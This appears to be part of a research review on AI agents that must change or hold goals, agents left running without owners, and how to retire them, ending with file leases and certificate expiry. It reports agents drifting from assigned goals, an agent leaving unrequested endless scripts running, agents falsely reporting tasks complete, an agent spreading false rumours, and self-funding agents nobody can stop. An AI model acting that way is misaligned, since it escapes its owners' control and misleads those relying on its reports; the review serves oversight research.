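A single success score would have hidden most of these differences. On retail tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same success score, although GPT-4o acknowledged far more of the changes. On airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged the most changes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more of the work. Some repeated lookups may have been sensible, since agents avoid stale facts by rereading. But with a rate of 89% within such short intervals, most of them must have been wasteful.

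The simulated customers followed a fixed list of goals and often announced each change. A customer who asks to unlock a card and then disputes a charge usually wants both done. These tasks therefore measure how well an agent moves on to something new, not whether it stops doing something the customer no longer wants.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, came closer to testing that. They used 165 tasks on working copies of websites, where an agent's clicks and entries have lasting effects. About 60% of the way through each task, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail.

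After a requirement was added, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about 50% of tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Mistral Large 3 reached only 23%. Most agents that adapted did so quickly. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 44% more tokens on average than in runs without the update, while Opus used 8% more. The extra tokens came mainly from longer reasoning rather than extra clicks. Token use usually rose most in tasks where the agent failed with or without the update.

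One agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent may have acknowledged the message, but it left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. Such an acknowledgement would count as a recovery under Rana and colleagues' definition, even though an agent also has to update whatever it has already entered, sent or started.

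Zou and colleagues' results are least informative about withdrawn requirements. Agents that were never told about the withdrawal often succeeded anyway, so success is weak evidence that an agent dropped the requirement when told to. Because the comparison runs used only the original request, they show that the update helped, but not how much better the agents would have done with the full request from the start.

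An operator doesn't have to rely on the model to abandon old work. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RETIRE that acts when a user revises a running task. It first takes away the old run's permission to publish, so that output from that run can't reach the application while the new one is starting. It then works out which finished computations the new run can reuse. RETIRE makes a change of instructions take effect reliably, but someone still has to give the new instruction.

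### Holding a goal that is still valid

In goal-drift experiments, the agent is supposed to keep its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The agents then received news articles and emails with arguments for pursuing profit instead. None contained a direct order to change the goal, so the original goal remained valid.

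The researchers compared the share of its budget that each agent invested in line with its goal, with and without this pressure. The drift score was the drop in that share, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. With a plainly worded goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift substantially.

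Menon and colleagues put newer models in the same simulation and found that they resisted such pressure. But several drifted from the assigned goal when they took over from a weaker model that had already done so. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 returned to the assigned goal. An agent can therefore inherit mistakes from the agent whose work it takes over.

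An ideal agent would change course for Rana and colleagues' customers and stay on course in the simulated fund. To do both, it has to judge whether the person asking has the authority to change its goal. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, and then the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the operator every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. The researchers counted following the operator as correct, but it would be a mistake in a deployment where the user is entitled to cancel the task.

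### Does a firm goal become harder to drop?

Another experiment by Arike and colleagues bears on the worry that training agents against drift makes them slower to drop a goal that no longer applies. They told agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then go back to cutting emissions. To switch back, an agent had to check the fund's size with a tool, recognise that it had reached the target, and sell the high-emission shares it had bought.

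All the models had more trouble switching back after pursuing the temporary goal for longer, though some had much more than others. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well even after 64. The models mostly failed by not acting. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, generally bought the right new shares but kept more and more of the old ones. Firm wording of the main goal had almost eliminated drift under outside pressure, but it did not prevent drift here.

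To find the cause, the researchers replaced the record of the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most models then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions doesn't explain the problem well. When the record instead showed the agent repeatedly giving the same kind of nonsense reply, drift increased as the record got longer. The researchers call this only suggestive evidence that agents tend to copy their own earlier behaviour.

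If that is right, good results under pressure can be misleading. An agent that repeats its past actions will seem to follow its goal while the goal stays the same, but it will keep acting the same way after the goal changes. Developers who test only for drift can't tell this agent from one that bases its actions on its goal.

Menon and colleagues tested a sharper change. After agents had maximised profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. They sent no message about the change, and the simulated emails and news now contained arguments for profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Both had resisted pressure to abandon their goal in the earlier test, so their failure to switch is consistent with the idea that firmness makes agents inflexible.

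But GPT-5.1 had resisted the pressure just as well, and it switched to the new goal immediately. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting also switched in most runs. So a model can resist pressure and still switch goals, at least in a simple simulation with two possible goals. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate how resistance to pressure affects switching.

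None of these experiments tests the worry directly. Researchers could do so by training several versions of one model to hold their goals more or less firmly, then measuring how quickly each version stops after a genuine cancellation and how often it accepts a false one. They would also need tasks that end without a new goal replacing them. In the fund simulations the agent always has another goal to move on to, and Zou and colleagues' users withdraw details but never the whole task. The *STALE* scenarios include unannounced changes, but these affect facts about a user rather than the agent's assignment.

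Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose a design meant to avoid the conflict. A fast process keeps the agent on its current goal from step to step, and a separate, slower process decides whether to revise the goal or ask a person. They argue that combining the two processes makes an agent either too rigid or too easily led. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment on this design.

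The separation seems sensible, but the proposed trigger would miss many lapsed goals. The slower process starts when the agent keeps departing from its goal despite corrections. An agent that is succeeding at a task nobody wants any more would not trigger it, so the slower process would also need to check from time to time whether the task still has a purpose.

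## AI agents left running without an owner or an end date

A language model runs only when it receives a request, so an AI agent can work for months only if other software keeps sending requests to its model. That software can keep running after the person who set it up has changed jobs or forgotten about it.

### What keeps an agent running

Four things let an agent persist:

- *A trigger* starts the model again. It may be an incoming message or a *cron job*, a task that a computer runs at set times.
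- *Stored memory* holds notes and unfinished tasks, so that a new session can take up old work.
- *Standing credentials*, such as passwords and access keys, let the agent use email, files or payment accounts without asking anyone each time.
- *A server and a model account* supply the computing for as long as someone pays.

Taking away something an agent depends on may stop it without retiring it. If a company's payment card expires and the server shuts down, the agent's keys may still work for anyone who has a copy. If someone wipes the agent's memory, a cron job with a fixed instruction, such as emailing the sales figures every Monday, still runs.

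Researchers have paid much more attention to giving agents memory than to taking permissions away. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 72 (17%) dealt with what authorises a stored item to influence an action, and 27 (6%) offered any way to roll back changes. These are counts of research papers, so they don't show how many commercial products have such controls.

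### Loops and leftover scripts in "Agents of Chaos"

The most detailed record of agents creating tasks with no end point comes from a laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, the team set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to probe them over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory, tools and schedules. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents could run commands on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

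OpenClaw can start an agent without a new message from a person, using either a cron job or a *heartbeat*. By default, the heartbeat prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. At that rate, an agent forgotten for a year will go through its checklist about 17,500 times.

Memory built up quickly too. *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), the project's online dashboard, lists 707 edits that three of the agents made to text files in 22 days, or about 32 a day. Seventy-one of the edits were to the agents' main memory files.

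Even an ordinary instruction could lack an end condition. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it repeatedly answered messages it had already answered. They first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and later restricted it to unread emails. In another test, a researcher asked two agents to remember all of their conversations. Each created a file that grew with every exchange, and neither had a rule for when to stop adding to it.

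Someone who didn't own the agents then tried four ways of getting them to loop:

1. The person asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
2. The person asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and monitor that same file. Ash started two background scripts, announced that the setup was complete, and left both running in endless loops.
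3. The person asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes.
4. The person told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. They went on to design a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

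The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that the last exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later version, which links to the raw logs, gives about one hour, after which the agents ended their own relay jobs, and omits the token count. The revised duration is more credible and makes the episode much less alarming. Even 60,000 tokens is a small amount, given that agents without help used about 13,000 tokens per question in the test with corrected files described in the previous section.

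The two scripts are better evidence of a lasting problem. Once started, they presumably needed no language model, so cancelling Ash's model account would not have stopped them. The owner hadn't asked for them and might not have known to look for them. When the person asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It then offered to build a larger version and left the existing scripts running.

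The study can't show how common this is. The researchers were looking for failures, and they ignored OpenClaw's security advice by letting outsiders talk to the agents. Ash and Flux both used the Kimi K2.5 model, so the loop tests provide no comparison with the two agents that used Claude Opus. Shapira and colleagues found that agents rarely created cron jobs unless their owners told them to, and many of those jobs failed to run until a software upgrade on 10 February.

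People can also mistake an agent for a runaway when it isn't one. The loop tests grew out of an earlier incident in which an owner saw two agents answering each other, panicked, and took Flux down. A user had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 of an agent acting after its owner had left or its project had ended are hard to find. One possible case appears in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), an interview with Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard. After a volunteer rejected code that an agent had offered to an open-source project, the agent spread false rumours about the volunteer. Weinstock describes the agent as having no owner, but outsiders could not distinguish this from an owner who kept quiet, and the agent may have been doing what that person still wanted.

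An agent can also lose its owner through ordinary staff turnover. Dodds (2026), in *When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break or keep running*, warns that when an engineer leaves a company, the agents they set up often stop working or keep running on the engineer's personal keys. This is plausible, because checking that a key is valid doesn't reveal whether its holder has left. However, Dodds was writing for Kody, which sells tools for managing agents' credentials, and the warning doesn't establish how often this happens.

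The survey evidence is also weak. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a survey that apparently came from Dataiku, which sells AI software. "Gone rogue" could cover anything from a wrong answer to a stolen password, so we can learn little from the headline figure about agents that outlast their purpose. There seem to be no independent figures on how many organisations keep an inventory of their agents, or how many revoke an agent's access when they retire it.

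The lack of known cases may mean that abandoned agents are rare, since somebody has to keep paying for them. But it could also mean that they are poorly detected. An owner who has left doesn't file an incident report, and an agent using a former employee's account may appear in the logs as that employee.

### Zittrain's warning

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, made the best-known case for limits on AI agents in a July 2024 Atlantic article, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". He explained it at greater length that October in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He compared such an agent to an object that keeps moving after a single push, and said that "whoever got it started might be long gone".

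He thought the need for money would not necessarily stop these agents. People can already reserve a domain name for ten years, and they could buy ten years of computing in the same way. In one of his examples, a person with a grudge pays $500 for an agent to harass someone wherever they appear online, and the agent continues after the buyer has forgotten the grudge.

Zittrain also worried that the world changes around an agent, often because other people's agents have entered it. He described two Amazon sellers who, long before language models, used simple programs to price the same used book. One program set its price about 1% below its rival's, and the other about 30% above. Each rule made sense against an ordinary competitor, but together they raised the price by roughly 29% a round. Starting from $20, the more expensive copy would pass $2 million after about 46 rounds, and its price did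 reach about $2.4 million.

He proposed that agents wind down after a certain amount of time, number of actions or degree of impact. He borrowed the idea from the internet's "time to live" rule, which limits how many times routers may pass on a packet of data before they discard it, so lost packets can't circulate forever. An agent that had used up its steps would pause until a person restarted it. Some agents would get higher limits, but the limits would be visible, so a website could be wary of an agent with a million steps.

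The three kinds of limit stop different faults. The table applies them to four cases: two episodes from the laboratory, an accounting agent's loop (described below), and an invented agent that sends a weekly report for a cancelled project.

| Case | Time limit | Limit on actions | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Flux answering each other | Would stop it | Would stop it | Probably too cheap to reach the cap |
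| Ash's endless scripts | Only if it covers programs the agent starts | No, because the scripts run without the agent | Probably too cheap to reach the cap |
| Accounting agent's loop | Only if shorter than an hour | Would stop it | Would stop it |
| Weekly report nobody needs | Would stop it | Only after many weeks | Probably too cheap to reach the cap |

A time limit is more useful than a limit on actions or spending for stopping an agent that keeps running after it has served its purpose, because such an agent may act and spend too little to reach the other two limits.

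Limits on actions also need a rule for *sub-agents*, which are agents that another agent launches to do parts of its task. Suppose an agent may take 100 steps and launches ten sub-agents, each of which launches ten more. If every sub-agent gets its own 100 steps, the total is 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,100 steps. The total stays within 100 only if the sub-agents' steps count toward the first agent's limit.

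One weakness of restarting agents by hand is that an owner with thirty agents due for renewal may approve them all without reviewing each one. Zittrain described similar behavior in another context, noting that people who want to see an animated hamster dance will grant an app whatever permissions it requests.

### The case that existing software is enough

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) think people with such fears underestimate the controls that online commerce already has. An agent usually acts by sending requests to another program through an interface called an *API*, and the company running the service decides which requests to accept. A pizza chain's server, for example, can refuse an agent's order for a thousand pizzas. Desai and Riedl also rely on training that makes models less likely to take harmful actions, and they want agents to explain themselves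 so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

Relying on the shop to catch a bad order works well when an agent orders a thousand pizzas, because the order looks wrong. It works less well when an agent orders two pizzas every Friday for a team that no longer exists. The order is small, the payment goes through, and the account has permission, so the shop can't tell from the request that the reason for it has gone. An explanation sent to the user doesn't help either if that user has left.

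### Labels, registries and spending caps since 2024

Zittrain also wanted an inventory of deployed agents, and labels that work like licence plates, which let the authorities trace a driver without making the driver's name public. To encourage labelling, he suggested capping the liability of people who label their agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (January 2025) still judged the available tools "largely insufficient". Zittrain co-organised a workshop on the subject in March 2026, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

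Labels remain easy to fake. Browsers and bots identify themselves to websites with a line of text that nobody verifies. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* cites Amazon's accusation that Comet, a product of the AI company Perplexity, presents itself as the ordinary Chrome browser. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without a label naming its owner, like a dog's collar, but this would only work if the agent identified itself as an agent.

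Registration is easier inside a single organisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an owner, a business purpose and a list of permitted tools before an agent receives any credentials, and giving the agent a permanent identity but permissions that expire quickly. It also recommends a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, since an agent approved to read a calendar might later be able to make payments.

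*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a trial registry of this kind on Amazon's cloud. Each of its six agents had to pass tests and get a person's approval before publication. The registry could also flag any published agent that had gone more than seven days without a new test. All six stayed within that period, so the trial didn't show whether anyone would act on a flag. Because the test measures only how well an agent performs, an agent could pass every week while producing a report that nobody reads.

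A spending cap needs less judgement. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security business Mandiant. An agent was correcting errors in a financial company's accounts when it came across a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to fix the record failed, and the agent kept trying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

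The company still wanted its accounts corrected, so this was a malfunction, not a case of an outdated objective, but a hard spending cap applies to both. At the agent's average rate of spending, a $500 cap would have stopped it within about 36 seconds. Churchill says the cap has to halt the agent, because a dashboard only helps if someone is looking at it. The account is second-hand and its original publishers sell security services, though the loop itself is plausible.

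None of these tools is a full procedure for retiring an agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for economies of agents, lists the retirement of dormant agents as an open problem, because an agent's identity, reputation and contracts can remain on record after it finishes its mission.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

An owner can design an agent to be hard to stop. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that run on blockchains, shared records that thousands of independent computers maintain. Such an agent can hold its own digital wallet and pay for its computing out of what it earns. Special hardware can seal its keys so that even the person who deployed it can't extract them. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can revive it years later by topping up the wallet.

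Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs agents with their own wallets that issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents. Some have survived and others have died out. The project shows that agents can fund themselves for a while, but not that any has outlived its owner. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* argues that today's leading models may well have the abilities an agent would need to sustain itself.

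The rest of Hu and Fangting's work is fiction. They wrote a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a named heir, and then looked for ways to defeat it. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. An agent could invent an owner by hiring people to pass identity checks. Each fix required more checks by outside institutions, which blockchains were meant to avoid.

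If nobody can stop such an agent directly, companies can still refuse to deal with it. Issuers of digital currencies can freeze its funds, and websites can remove it from their listings. Outsiders contained the PlugX program in a similar way, through an address it depended on, but an agent able to adapt might find another supplier.

### Retiring one agent

Most agents run on ordinary servers, and their owners can switch them off. The difficulty is finding everything that belongs to them. Suppose a company closes a warehouse where an agent checks for late deliveries every morning, emails suppliers and orders replacements through a manager's account. The person in charge first lists the agent's schedules, keys, sub-agents and unfinished tasks, and then works through five steps:

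1. *Stop the schedules.* This includes heartbeats, cron jobs, message triggers and any scripts the agent started. Otherwise the agent may wake up the next morning and order goods for an empty building.
2. *Revoke the credentials.* The company cancels each key at the service that issued it, because deleting the agent's copy leaves other copies working. This limits the damage from any schedule that the first step missed. If the agent used the manager's own account, the manager needs new keys too.
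3. *Close the sub-agents.* One of them may have its own schedule and keys for chasing a particular supplier. If the company deletes only the main agent, that helper can keep sending emails with no record of who is responsible for it.
4. *Settle the open tasks.* A person completes, cancels or hands over every order and promise. Without this step, a supplier may deliver to a closed warehouse or wait for a reply that never comes.
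5. *Check for later activity.* Attempts to use a cancelled key, new emails or fresh charges all point to something the earlier steps missed.

*L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, automates part of this. When someone retires an agent, the system deletes its permissions so that nothing can run under its identity again. It also retires any sub-agents, starting with those furthest down the chain, which makes sense because the parent's record may be the only list of its children. In the warehouse, the company should therefore keep the main agent's record until it has dealt with the sub-agents, even though the main agent can no longer act.

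Revoking an agent's credentials early can leave work unfinished. If the agent has paid for an order but not yet sent the delivery address, a person has to send it using their own access. Waiting for the agent to finish everything is riskier, because new tasks may keep arriving.

Restoring an old version of the agent doesn't settle its open tasks either. *L3M* can return files to an earlier state, but it can't take back a web request already sent. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent restarted from a saved copy can send its earlier requests again, so a supplier could receive the same order twice. The company could catch the duplicates by keeping a record of completed payments and messages outside the agent.

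How long to keep checking depends on the least frequent job. A missed daily job will show up within a day, but a month-end job may take 31 days, and one that renews a yearly contract could take a year. The company should look at server and billing records instead of asking the agent whether it has finished. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task complete when the state of the system contradicted it.

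Clearing the agent's memory and cancelling its server can wait until these checks are over. *L3M* also puts clearing an agent's memory after removing its permissions. Investigators may need the old notes to trace an unexpected order, but a new agent that inherits them could resume the warehouse's unfinished work. Cancelling the server first would save a little money but might destroy the logs that show what the agent had left running elsewhere.

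## Permissions that expire unless renewed: file leases and web certificates

Retiring the warehouse agent takes so much work because each of its keys stays valid until someone finds and cancels it. With *expiry by default*, a key the company overlooked would expire when nobody renewed it. Software permissions are easy to renew, whereas a Gator mine's timer can't be extended once the mine is on the ground. File leases and web certificates both rely on renewal, and have been used long enough for its drawbacks to be known.

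### Leases on files

Computers on a network often keep local copies of files from a shared server to avoid fetching them repeatedly. These copies don't update when the original changes, so they can go stale, like an AI agent's observations. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed giving each copy a time limit.

A *lease* lets a workstation use its copy for a fixed term. During that term, the server won't accept a change to the file unless the workstation approves it. In Gray and Cheriton's example, the file is a typesetting program and the term is 10 seconds:

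1. The workstation fetches the program and receives a 10-second lease with it.
2. Someone runs the program again five seconds later. The workstation uses its local copy without contacting the server.
3. Once the 10 seconds are up, the workstation has to contact the server before using the copy again. The server renews the lease and sends the new version if there is one.
4. When someone installs a new version, the server requests approval from every workstation with a current lease. A workstation that approves also discards its old copy.
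5. If a workstation doesn't reply, the server waits until that lease runs out and then installs the new version.

The last step works even if the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, because the lease expires without a message from either side. A server that crashes can recover in a similar way. It only has to keep a record of the longest term it has granted and wait that long before accepting any changes.

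The main alternative to leases, used in a later version of the Andrew file system, was to let workstations keep their copies indefinitely and notify them of changes. If a notice didn't get through, the server accepted the change anyway, and the workstation could go on using the old file without any sign of a problem. To limit how long this could last, Andrew had workstations check in every ten minutes.

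Leases depend on reasonably accurate clocks. If a workstation's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the workstation may keep using a file after the lease has expired on the server. The opposite errors only cause some unnecessary renewals. A workstation can avoid overrunning its lease by stopping slightly early, by a margin that covers the message delay and the largest expected clock error. A clock that runs 1% slow takes 10.1 seconds to count 10, so the margin for clock error on a 10-second lease is about a tenth of a second.

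### Choosing the term of a lease

Shortening a lease means renewing it more often, but lengthening it means a longer wait when a workstation crashes. If a workstation reads a file *R* times per second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, each renewal covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* more. The workstation therefore makes 1/(1 + *Rt*) as many requests as it would if it checked before every read.

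Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second while a workstation recompiled a large program. The table applies their formula to that rate, ignoring clock margins and message delays.

| Lease term | Renewals, compared with checking every time | Longest wait for a crashed workstation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None |
| 1 second | 54% | 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 2% | 60 seconds |
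| Unlimited | 0% | Unlimited |

Most of the saving in server traffic comes from the first few seconds of a lease. With a 10-second lease, the server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with an unlimited one, so there was little reason to accept the risks of a permission that never ends. The measurements covered a single workstation and did not include files that several people were editing, but the calculated results for ten workstations sharing a file were similar. On a slow network, where each exchange took a tenth of a second, 10-second leases slowed responses by about 10% compared with unlimited ones, and 30-second leases by less than 4%.

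A server can also reduce message traffic by covering many files with one lease. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues developed this idea for larger networks. They found in simulations of web traffic that it could cut server messages by 40%.

A lease expires when its holder stops renewing it, whether or not the holder still needs the file. A workstation that is running normally can renew indefinitely, even if it no longer needs the file.

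### Certificates as dated facts

A web certificate contains more information about the world than a lease does, and that information can become false. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site sends the browser a *certificate*, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. The company that signs it, called a *certificate authority*, first checks that the applicant controls the domain, usually by asking them to place a random code on the site or in the domain's records. The site keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to prove its identity.

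Suppose a shop gets a one-year certificate in January and sells its domain name in March. The shop still has the private key and a certificate that browsers accept until the following January. If it can intercept a customer's traffic, it can impersonate the new owner's site.

The maximum lifetime of certificates was once five years, and browsers had reduced it to 398 days by 2020. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to reduce it further. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. The rules took effect that May, according to Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Results of Review Period*, and set this schedule:

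| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Certificates a site needs per year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

The 47-day limit leaves a small margin for authorities that want to issue 45-day certificates. Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, explained that many sites renew after two-thirds of a certificate's life, which is day 30 for a 45-day certificate. That leaves 15 days to fix a failed renewal.

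The ballot's main argument is that a certificate describes a "point in time state of reality". The authority checked the facts on the day it issued the certificate, and they are less likely to still be true each day after that.

Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, measured how often this makes impersonation possible. They looked for three events: a domain getting a new owner, a site leaving a hosting company that held its private key, and a private key leaking. Their separate counts add up to about 9,200 newly affected domains per day, although their abstract gives a total of more than 15,000. They also calculated by how much shorter certificate lifetimes would have reduced the number of days on which someone other than the domain's owner held a usable certificate.

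| Event | 215-day limit | 90-day limit | 45-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain changes hands | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Site leaves its hosting company | 45% | 75% | 98% |
| Private key leaks | 44% | 75% | 90% |

Only 1% of the leaks came more than 90 days after the certificate was issued, so a 90-day limit would have prevented very few of them, but it would have limited how long each leaked key remained useful. The calculation assumes that nobody renews a certificate after the facts have changed, so its results are somewhat optimistic.

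### Why recall was unreliable

Authorities can also *revoke* a certificate before it expires, which is a form of recall. This protects people only if someone notices the problem and reports it, the authority publishes the revocation, and the browser looks it up.

Revocation often failed in the browser. Ma and colleagues report that Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary certificates for revocation, because the checks slowed browsing and revealed which sites people visited. Firefox and Safari did check, but usually accepted the certificate if no answer came back. An attacker who can intercept a connection to a website can normally block the revocation check too, so the check was likely to fail in the situation it was meant for. Expiry doesn't have this weakness because the browser compares the date in the certificate with the computer's own clock.

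People are also slow to revoke certificates. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, searched for certificates that matched private keys people had accidentally published online. In September 2025 they found 2,622 leaked keys with unexpired certificates, and owners or authorities had revoked only 80. The team sent more than 4,300 emails to warn the owners, and 9% of those contacted replied. The team then asked nine authorities to revoke the certificates directly.

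By January 2026, 1,534 of the certificates had expired, 484 showed up as revoked, and at least 84 still worked. The tool checked the expiry date first, so some of the expired certificates had probably been revoked as well. Even so, expiry had invalidated at least as many certificates as the months-long campaign by a security company and Google can be shown to have invalidated.

Revoking many certificates at once also causes disruption. In October 2026 the certificate authority GoDaddy revoked 404,607 certificates because of policy errors, which affected some Gibraltar government websites (Ahmed, 2026, *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*). Mozilla's *GoDaddy*, an incident record from the same month, concerns a delayed revocation by the company.

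Since Ma and colleagues' study, Firefox has started downloading a compact list of revoked certificates, about 300 kilobytes a day, which it checks without contacting anyone. This makes revocation more useful for Firefox users, but revocation still depends on someone reporting the problem.

### The objections to 47 days

The most detailed objections came from HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, in the thread that Wilson (2025) opened with *Discussion Period Begins*. HARICA argued that the interval between checks should depend on how often the facts change. People sometimes change their names, but governments issue passports for five or ten years because replacing everyone's passport annually would cost a lot and achieve little. HARICA asked what share of domains change owners each year, and suggested monitoring domain registries for those changes instead of rechecking every site.

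It also pointed out that an old certificate is useful only to someone who can redirect or intercept traffic, and that a well-placed attacker could do harm even with a five-day certificate. HARICA was willing to accept 100 days but not 47, partly because authorities would have to issue about eight times as many certificates, but it still voted for the ballot.

Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* collects the reasons that four of the abstaining authorities gave. SECOM, in Japan, could not explain why the limit should be 47 days instead of 90. TWCA, in Taiwan, feared that sites unable to automate renewal would give up encryption, because browsers show a more alarming warning for an expired certificate than for a site with no certificate. Helme, who has long campaigned for shorter lifetimes, considers that unrealistic.

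There is little evidence of attacks. Ma and colleagues had no data on whether anyone had exploited the certificates they counted, though known malicious actors controlled some of them. Members of the CA/Browser Forum raised the lack of evidence of widespread attacks, according to its minutes (2025). Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the ballot, replied that by the time such evidence existed it would be too late.

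The figures support a limit of about 90 days much more clearly than one of 47. A 90-day limit removes 75% to 87% of the risky days. A 45-day limit removes another 10 to 22 percentage points but doubles the number of renewals. Whether that is worth it depends mostly on how much effort renewal takes. HARICA's passport comparison is weak on this point, since renewing a passport takes a person's time and renewing a certificate can be fully automatic.

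### How often to renew

HARICA's principle can be put into a formula. Suppose someone reviews a permission every *T* days and ends it if the reason for it has gone. Each review costs *c*, so reviewing costs *c/T* per day. The circumstances change at an average rate of *λ* times per day, and after a change the permission does *h* of harm per day until the next review. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two reviews, so the permission is out of date for *T*/2 days on average. This gives:

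**Daily cost = c/T + λhT/2**

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

**T = √(2c/λh)**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review costs $50, circumstances change once every 200 days, and an outdated permission does $400 of harm per day. The best interval between reviews is √(100/2), or about 7 days, and the total cost is about $14 per day. Reviewing daily would cost $51 per day, and reviewing every 30 days would cost about $32. An interval twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25% more, so the choice doesn't have to be exact.

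The formula makes several assumptions:

- Changes are random and rare compared with reviews.
- The harm is the same every day.
- Every review notices every change.
- Ending a permission costs nothing, and no reviewer ends one that is still needed.

If each review misses 20% of changes, an outdated permission has a 20% chance of lasting one extra interval, a 4% chance of lasting a second, and so on. These extra intervals add 0.25*T* to the average time an outdated permission lasts, bringing it to 0.75*T*. The best interval is then about 5.8 days, and the cost rises to about $17 per day.

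If reviewers approve almost everything and miss 90% of changes, the average becomes 9.5*T*. The formula then gives a review interval of 1.6 days, at about $62 per day. Reviews that frequent would probably be even less careful, so improving them would be better than holding more.

Lifetimes fall more slowly than costs because the best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of a review. If automation cut that cost by a factor of 100, from $50 to 50 cents, the best interval would shrink by a factor of 10, from 7 days to about 17 hours. Similarly, if circumstances changed a hundred times less often, the best interval would be ten times longer.

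### When nobody renews in time

Expiry by default can stop a system that people still need. On 31 August 2026, customers of Microsoft's Exchange Online email service couldn't connect to their mailboxes. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reproduces an error message stating that an internal certificate had expired. Microsoft confirmed the outage, but the explanation that someone forgot to renew a certificate is based on that message.

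The figure in *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) comes from DigiCert, which sells certificates and software for managing them, so it may be too high. If a failure does cost $250,000 and staff forget one renewal in a thousand, outages add an average of $250 to the cost of each renewal. In the example above, that would raise *c* from $50 to $300 and the best interval from 7 days to about 17. People who renew by hand therefore have a good reason to want longer terms.

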